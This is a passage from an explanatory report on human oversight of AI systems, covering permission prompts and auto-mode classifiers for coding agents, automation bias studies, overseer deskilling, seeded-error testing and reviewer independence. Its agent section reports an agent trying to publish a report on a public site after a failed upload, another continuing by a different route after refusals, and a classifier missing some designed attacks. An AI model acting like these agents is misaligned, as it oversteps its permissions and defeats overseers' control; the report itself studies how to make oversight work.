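An organisation that lacks the resources for this can give its overseers fewer outputs to review. Sterz and colleagues describe tools that preselect cases for review, such as software that filters out obviously fair evaluations of job applicants. In another method, conformal prediction, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system uses it, and if it has several, a person picks among them. Both methods save a great deal of time, but people never see the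 errors in cases that the software wrongly classifies as easy.

Random samples can expose such errors. Checking 100 of the 1,000 outputs takes three hours and 20 minutes. On average, two of the 100 are wrong, and the overseer would catch one or two of them. This protects very few of the people affected that day, but over several weeks the results can show whether the error rate is rising and whether the preselection tool is missing a certain kind of mistake. In their seminar report, Langer and colleagues also mention reviewing a case when the affected person asks for it. That depends on people knowing that a system was involved and having some reason to suspect a mistake.

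### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents are systems that can use tools to act, for instance by running code or sending messages. An agent can take hundreds of actions in one session, usually faster than a person can review them. Most evidence on how people oversee agents comes from software development, where the developer using the agent is often its only overseer.

The usual safeguard has been a permission prompt, in which the agent asks the developer for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone does not prove that they approve without reading, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of requests were bad. But in Anthropic's tests, reviewers stopped fewer than one in seven planted dangerous commands. A quarter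 of interactive sessions now start with permission checks switched off.

Experience seems to make people less inclined to approve each action individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed about 750 sessions.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who did not. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the result fits Anthropic's usage data. It also suggests that reviewing code is not enough, since a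 command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The prompts can also be uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some overlap. The reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often approval works.

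Overseers of agents have to move much of their attention away from single actions. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and points out that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This is only weak evidence of safety, because people who interrupt are paying attention to the task but not necessarily to its risks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

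Overseers now do much of their work before the agent starts. They decide which files, accounts and networks it may use, and they can review its plan. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they seem to engage with plans more than with permission prompts, although some rejections may be matters of taste. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that a permission that made sense at the start may not suit what the agent does later.

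Individual approval still makes sense for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible. At two minutes per action, reviewing the eight irreversible ones out of 1,000 would take 16 minutes, while reviewing all 1,000 would take 33 hours. The estimate is probably too low for many jobs, because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and a harmless-looking script can hide an irreversible step. But even if the true share were ten times higher, one person could review the irreversible actions in under three hours.

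For the remaining actions, overseers can rely on alerts. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have run by default in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do. An overseer who receives such an alert has to consider both the blocked command and what the agent was trying to achieve. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

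Overseers also need to sample the actions that a classifier allowed, because it raises no alerts for the dangerous ones it misses. Even after improvements, Anthropic's classifier missed 7% of the attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research in tests. Those attacks were built to defeat it, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, even though it has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption.

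Finally, overseers need stop conditions, rules that halt or restrict an agent even when nobody is watching. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the agent can make no progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This brings a person back when something unusual is happening, but it also brings back the prompts that people tend to approve without much thought. A safer rule for serious work would pause the agent until the overseer had read the log and decided whether the task should continue. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible where many agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before they are deployed.

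## How well do overseers catch errors?

Overseers often miss errors, particularly when the AI system is better at the task than they are. Researchers can measure this in experiments on hiring, lending and medicine, where they know the right answer and can count the errors people miss. In most of these experiments, a person receives a system's advice and makes the final decision, like the radiologist or the hiring manager in the earlier examples.

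### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether human oversight stops a biased system from discriminating. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals and asked them to choose among applicants for jobs or loans (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

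The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done two short tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the second, which stood in for a loan, they received a small sum that tripled in value and decided how much of it to give back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

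Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from a fair model and a third saw grades from a generic model. The researchers warned the generic-model group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Both groups with a model could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

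Overseers can ignore much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias. The professionals did not follow the models closely. Even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the generic models as often as the fair ones. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those with a fair model showed no such preference, and those with a generic model discriminated against women and Italians.

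Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because most participants would have earned more by following either kind of model. That description fits how participants generally treated the advice, but it does not explain why a warning and a visible breakdown of the grades failed to stop the bias. Participants' own preferences also affected their choices about as much with a model as without one, so a fair model did not neutralise those preferences.

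The stakes were only a few euros, and the payment scheme rewarded performance rather than fairness, so a participant who noticed the discrimination had no financial reason to resist it. Real workplaces may be similar. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

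### Are people and AI better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

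On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

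Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference. The AI was equally accurate in both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. In the hotel task, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, for a net loss of four correct answers in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this explanation.

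This is awkward for oversight, since organisations often buy an AI system because it outperforms their staff. Such systems are also becoming more common. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion piece, the best AI model answered 39% of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly in late 2023 and roughly 94% by 2026, compared with roughly 65% for human experts.

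However, the averages do not prove that such systems should run without overseers. The meta-analysis pooled measures such as accuracy and error rates, but an overseer's main purpose is to reduce harm. An overseer who wrongly overrides a few harmless outputs may still be worth employing if she also stops a fatal one. Researchers would have to weigh errors by their consequences to determine whether she is.

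### When the advice is wrong

The clearest evidence of automation bias comes from the experiment with 27 radiologists mentioned earlier. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the details. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group gave the right rating:

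| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures compare bad advice with good advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and the answers did not affect any patient's care.

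In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, even though the AI gave them no wrong advice to follow in these cases.

An AI system that is usually right can improve care overall even if people rarely catch its mistakes. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, also covered by Sánchez, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. But patients whose cancers the system misses may still be worse off than if a radiologist had read their scans unaided.

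The problem also arises when people believe the advice comes from a human. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Diagnoses written by language models are also hard to check, because a radiologist can look again at a highlighted region of a scan, but checking a written argument takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on complex written cases, against 74% for those with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their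 first impressions.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. This does not show whether they would have noticed a serious mistake in its assessment.

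### Do overseers lose their skill?

An overseer who rarely does the task herself may become worse at recognising errors in it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection tools in late 2021 and used them on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after it.

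Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4%. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study cannot prove that AI caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies almost doubled in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided in the first, although the difference was not statistically significant. Either reliance on AI had cancelled out its benefit,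 or something else about the patients or the work had changed. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, stayed almost the same per colonoscopy.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, but once it was removed, most of the gain disappeared after adjusting for differences between patients.

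Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to oversight, because an overseer normally keeps working alongside the system. The Norwegian trial also had weaknesses. Some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and the trial ran long enough for them to have improved through ordinary practice.

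The World Economic Forum piece recommends that staff regularly work without the system, as pilots regularly fly without autopilot. This is a sensible precaution against a plausible risk, and an employer that records the results also learns how well its overseers can do the task unaided. But neither colonoscopy study tested whether such practice preserves skill.

### Which measures have helped?

Training in how AI systems work does not seem to be enough by itself for overseers to catch errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious cases. They could consult a language model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious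 errors in three of the six cases. The second group reasoned significantly worse. As Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

**Warnings about particular outputs** have done better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's reliability. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

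The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so it might be less useful for errors that all the models share. The errors that researchers inserted for the trial may not resemble those shared errors. Still, the result fits the signal detection account of oversight, because the traffic light gave the physicians extra information about each case.

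**Explanations** alone have a poor record of helping people catch errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of use. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that explanations sometimes even increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

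Feedback may make explanations more useful. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answer after each case. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, so people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

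When people received explanations without feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination did an estimated 0.30 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty range included zero. This second estimate rests on only 24 of the 370 results, and no study directly compared feedback with no feedback. The estimate is a good reason to run that experiment, but it does not yet show that feedback works.

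Feedback is also hard to provide in some jobs. A radiologist can learn from a later scan or biopsy that she missed a cancer, but an employer would have to create feedback for its hiring managers, for instance by having colleagues assess a sample of rejected candidates from scratch.

**Forming a judgment before seeing the AI system's recommendation** has some experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested designs meant to interrupt quick agreement with an AI system, including this one. As a group, the designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer should expect complaints and attempts to get round them.

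Organisations could help overseers by inserting errors on purpose, called **seeded errors**, and telling overseers which ones they missed. Seeding would also make errors less rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images that resembled X-rayed luggage missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. But the physician trials used seeded errors to measure performance rather than improve it, so they cannot show whether regular seeding makes overseers more vigilant.

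**Workload limits** have a good rationale but less direct evidence. Participants were asked for 12 decisions in the hiring experiment and six cases in the physician trials, so neither reproduced the fatigue of checking hundreds of outputs a day. The participants may have been more alert than real overseers.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that these failures undermine much of the law on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight that the policies require. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without addressing the underlying problems.

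The second flaw is more serious. If critics consider a risk score unreliable, an agency that wants to use it can reply that an official will review every score and may override it. If the official rarely recognises a bad score, the review protects few people but still helps the agency justify using the score. If a bad score then causes harm, the agency can blame the official for not catching it, although the agency chose the algorithm.

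The EDPS also warns that when a system has a human overseer, the organisation using it and the people it affects may assume that someone will notice every anomaly, and so rely on the system too much.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues that organisations should use human overseers only when the overseers have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand.

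One reply is that people can oversee AI systems well under the right conditions. The bird experiment shows this on a small scale, and The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in Britain who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. Berger and colleagues add that people had no chance to learn in much of the research. On this view, the remedy for poor oversight is to select, train and equip overseers properly, and then test them.

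This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human oversight can never work, but it shares much with the position of Green, who also wants evidence. The two positions differ mainly on what should happen before the evidence exists. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a deployer can start using a system before anyone has measured how well its overseers perform. Given the results above, requiring evidence before deployment, as Green proposes, seems safer, at least where an error could cause serious harm and deployment can wait.

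Another reply is that oversight has value apart from accuracy. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and the prevention of bias. Someone who is refused a loan may want to put her case to a person who can understand it, change the decision and answer for the result. Even if a purely automatic refusal is correct, she may feel that it treats her as a data point.

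These benefits are real, but they do not require a person to check every output. An appeals officer who reads only contested cases can listen, give reasons and take responsibility. The benefits also depend on the officer having the time and authority to change the outcome. An organisation that employs people for these reasons should not present their involvement as proof that its system is safe.

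### How an organisation can test its own overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist turns the law into questions that an auditor can answer quickly, such as whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has had training on the system's limits, and whether someone has told her about automation bias.

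Checklists are better at showing that oversight is inadequate than at showing that it works. An auditor doesn't need an experiment to see that a missing stop button is a failure. But even when every box is ticked, the auditor doesn't know whether the overseer would recognise when to press the button. The list could also be extended indefinitely, with items on skills, rest breaks, maximum shifts and much else. Without concrete standards, according to the paper, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible.

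In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period, and the organisation counts how often they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. An experiment can also compare two designs, such as different screens or shift lengths. Such tests need time and staff who know how to study human behaviour, which a small company may not have. A reasonable compromise is to use the checklist first, then run an experiment if the answers leave real doubt or the possible harm is serious.

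The employer with the interview-scoring tool could test its hiring managers on 500 old applications that senior staff have carefully assessed, with wrong scores inserted into 50 of them. The other 450 would show how many false alarms each manager raises.

The more errors an employer seeds, the more precisely it can estimate an overseer's catch rate. A manager who catches 35 of 50 seeded errors, or 70%, probably has a true catch rate between about 56% and 81%. If she had caught seven of ten, the range would be about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to tell whether she catches nearly nine in ten errors or fewer than half.

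The employer should also measure how well the managers and the tool each perform alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' results show why a catch rate is not enough. A manager can catch many errors and still make the final decisions worse by overriding good scores. If she does, the employer could limit her overrides to the kinds of cases where they help, such as garbled transcripts.

A test like this will probably overstate how well managers catch errors, because they know they are being watched and because one score in ten is wrong, which may be far more than they see at work. The employer could instead add a few fictional applicants with wrong scores to the normal queue over several months. If it removes these files before they affect anyone's ranking, no real applicant loses an interview when a manager misses an error. This would avoid the danger that led AESIA to restrict its forced-error mode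 to test environments. The employer should tell managers that it does this, but not when, and show them which errors they missed.

Inserted errors should resemble the system's real ones. Absurd scores are easy to spot, and a manager who catches them all may still overlook scores that are slightly too low for everyone with a certain accent. Past discrepancy reports are a good source of realistic examples, although they contain only errors that someone noticed.

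Fairness is harder to test because there may be no agreed right answer. One approach is to give different managers the same application with only the applicant's gender changed, and see whether they override the score equally often. This tests both the managers and the tool for bias, which the Italian and German results suggest is necessary. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of that research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and continuously monitoring outcomes.

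In medicine, Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with a system and auditing how well they work without it. Both cost less than a full experiment, but nobody has yet validated them as safety indicators. A falling override rate could mean that the system has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking its output, and only a test with known errors can show which.

It is unclear how often an organisation should repeat these tests. The compliance paper raises the question of retesting after software updates and staff changes but does not settle it. An organisation has a strong reason to retest when an update changes the kinds of error a system makes, because overseers who learned to recognise the old errors may not recognise the new ones.

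## Why separate overseers from operators?

Some overseers miss errors because they are too close to the work they check. They may judge their own work too leniently, be paid according to output, share the operator's assumptions, or be unable to overrule a superior. A test with seeded errors would show how many wrong scores a hiring manager lets through, but more training won't help if she does so because her bonus depends on filling the post. Each problem has its own remedy, so an organisation that simply brings in "someone independent" may get a kind of independence that doesn't fix its problem.

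### Four problems with closeness

People tend to be lenient about decisions they have already made. A manager who chose an interview-scoring tool has a reason to believe its scores, because inaccurate scores would reflect badly on her choice. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, warns that organisations may evaluate themselves more leniently than outsiders would. The remedy is a reviewer who had no part in the decision and has no reason to defend it, though she can work for the same organisation.

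Pay can lead an overseer to let an error pass even when she notices it. If the hiring manager lets bad scores through to meet her targets, a new reviewer with the same targets would soon do the same. The employer has to change what the reviewer gains and loses, for instance by paying her from a budget that the recruiting team does not control.

Shared assumptions can mislead honest people who have no targets to meet. If the vendor has told the whole department that its tool copes well with regional accents, neither the manager nor her colleague will look for accent errors. To avoid this, the second reviewer needs different training, different data or a method that does not start from the tool's output.

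Rank matters when the person who notices a problem is junior to the person causing it. *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making* examined serious safety events in commercial aviation from 2000 to 2020 and found that in most of them the captain was flying while the co-pilot monitored. Research from the 1990s had found the same pattern. This suggests that rank contributed but doesn't prove it, since captains may take the controls more often when conditions are difficult.

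Airlines have tried to fix this with crew resource management, training they developed after accidents that investigators blamed on the crew. Shively, Lachter and colleagues write that one of its aims is for pilots to seek their teammates' opinions. The pattern persisted despite the training, so courses in speaking up are probably not enough. An overseer also needs formal authority to stop the work, and a boss other than the person she has to correct.

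Among other questions, NTIA wants auditors to ask whether someone with enough power, and no direct part in developing or operating the system, reviews it internally. That would address the problems of rank and of people judging their own work. It might not solve the other two, because a powerful executive may answer for the same sales targets and have heard the same things about the tool.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

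The cost of shared assumptions is easy to underestimate. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of a system's errors, like the overseer in the signal detection example who caught 14 out of 20. If their misses are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, they both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors. If their misses tend to coincide, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

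Here m is the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same errors. The term m² is the share both would miss if their misses were independent. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability m is m(1 − m), and multiplying it by ρ gives the covariance, which is how much more often the two misses coincide than they would by chance. With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of errors, more than twice the 9% for independent reviewers.

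| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss | Out of 20 errors | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.8 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | about 2.9 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 3.9 | 35% |
| 0.75 | 24.75% | about 5 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 6 | 0% |

A less skilled outsider can therefore be more useful than an equally skilled colleague. Suppose the outsider misses half of all errors, but independently of the first reviewer. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of errors, compared with 19.5% for two good reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. The outsider is more useful than the colleague as long as she misses fewer than 65% of errors.

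Separating overseers from operators cannot make their reviews completely independent, however, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50%. Each still misses 30% overall. But two reviewers who never communicate will both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% of all errors, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19.

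AI systems add another source of correlated errors, since both reviewers usually see the same output. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience, and they would probably have swayed a second radiologist who saw them too. Hiding the AI's answer from one reviewer might reduce shared errors more than recruiting that reviewer from another department.

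The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, but an employer can estimate the real figure. It could plant 50 errors in a set of work and have two managers review it separately. If each misses 15 and their misses are independent, they should both miss about four or five of the same errors. If they both miss the same ten, the correlation is about 0.5, and the employer should look for a different kind of second reviewer rather than a more careful one.

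A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 5% of correct outputs and either can send an output back, together they will flag nearly 10%. In the earlier example of 980 correct outputs a day, that means about 96 false alarms instead of 49.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that independence changes what checkers report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to commission yearly audits from outside auditors, who visit three times per audit to measure emissions. The plants chose and paid these auditors.

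In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more.

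At plants that kept the old system, many of the audits were false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, but back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

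The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so better auditors don't explain the drop. Average pollution at the plants under the new arrangement also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

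In Gujarat, the same audit firms became much more truthful when their income stopped depending on the client. This is encouraging, because some psychologists doubt that incentives can do much about bias. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat firms were still not entirely truthful under the new system, as 39% of their particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

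The trial tested several changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but all the assigned auditors became eligible for it at the same time. The researchers expected the changes to depend on one another. A flat fee from a central fund does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee does not cover the cost of the measurements.

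These findings apply best to outside AI auditors whose clients choose and pay them, and they also raise questions about the independence of evaluators who work inside AI companies. They apply less well to a hiring manager, who isn't competing for clients and whose judgment can't be checked by repeating a measurement with an instrument. Back-checks also require a right answer to compare against, and there may not be one when the question is whether a score is fair.

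Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, and a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before the trial, the regulator cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. Random assignment would achieve little if only two or three firms could evaluate an advanced AI system, and more truthful reports would probably not change a company's behaviour if no one acted on them.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

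The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets Boeing employees approve some designs on its behalf. It did so for the 737 MAX, whose MCAS software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that the arrangement did not ensure these employees were adequately independent. FAA engineers struggled to balance their own certification work with overseeing Boeing's, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA was also short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

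The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is harsher. The committee's Democratic staff blamed faulty technical assumptions, pressure to keep up production, Boeing's lack of transparency and "regulatory capture", meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to police. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so it is hard to blame the result on a few people who broke the rules.

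Several of the problems with closeness probably overlapped at Boeing, where staff were assessing their own employer's design while the company was under production pressure and had made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. The case is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because there was no comparable aircraft that independent staff had certified, and too many things went wrong at once to tell how much the delegation mattered.

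The 737 MAX also shows that separating overseers from the organization they oversee can leave them without the knowledge they need. The FAA's own officials did not work for Boeing, and they misjudged MCAS partly because they knew too little about it. House investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from them. Working for Boeing did not guarantee understanding either, since the investigators concluded that the aircraft's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

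The closest parallel in AI is a provider that assesses its own system while a regulator relies on the provider's documents. A separate body doing the assessment would face the same difficulty as the FAA unless it could see the test results and had engineers who could interpret them. The case is less informative about daily oversight of a system in use, because Boeing's staff were approving a design rather than watching flights.

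### The case against distance

Insiders usually know more about an AI system than outside reviewers do. NTIA notes that organisations assessing their own systems benefit from access to relevant material, and that in 2024 internal evaluations of AI were more mature than independent ones. A radiologist who has the patient's history has a similar advantage over a remote reviewer without it.

Outsiders also tend to check work late. In Gujarat, the typical back-check took place ten days after the audit, which is soon enough for a factory that pollutes all year. But an air traffic controller may have only minutes to separate two aircraft. A monthly review of head scans can improve the tool or the hospital's procedures, but it comes too late to help a patient who was bleeding three weeks earlier.

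Adding overseers can also divide responsibility so that nobody acts. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether crews resist automation bias better than individuals. In the study, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses, but it missed six events and made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always right.

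Pairs did no better than individuals. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the averages for all crews: they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. If both members of a pair had watched the instruments and missed events independently at that rate, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. Neither ordering the students to verify the aid's advice nor displaying the word "Verify" beside it made a significant difference. Students whose training explained automation bias followed fewer wrong recommendations, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

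Skitka and colleagues tested one kind of second overseer, a busy colleague watching the same screen. Many workplaces offer no more separation than this, but the experiment is not a fair test of every kind of second overseer. The co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work through while they monitored the same instruments as the pilots. The participants were students, but automation bias also appeared in a companion study of two-person crews of real pilots, though that study had no solo group for comparison.

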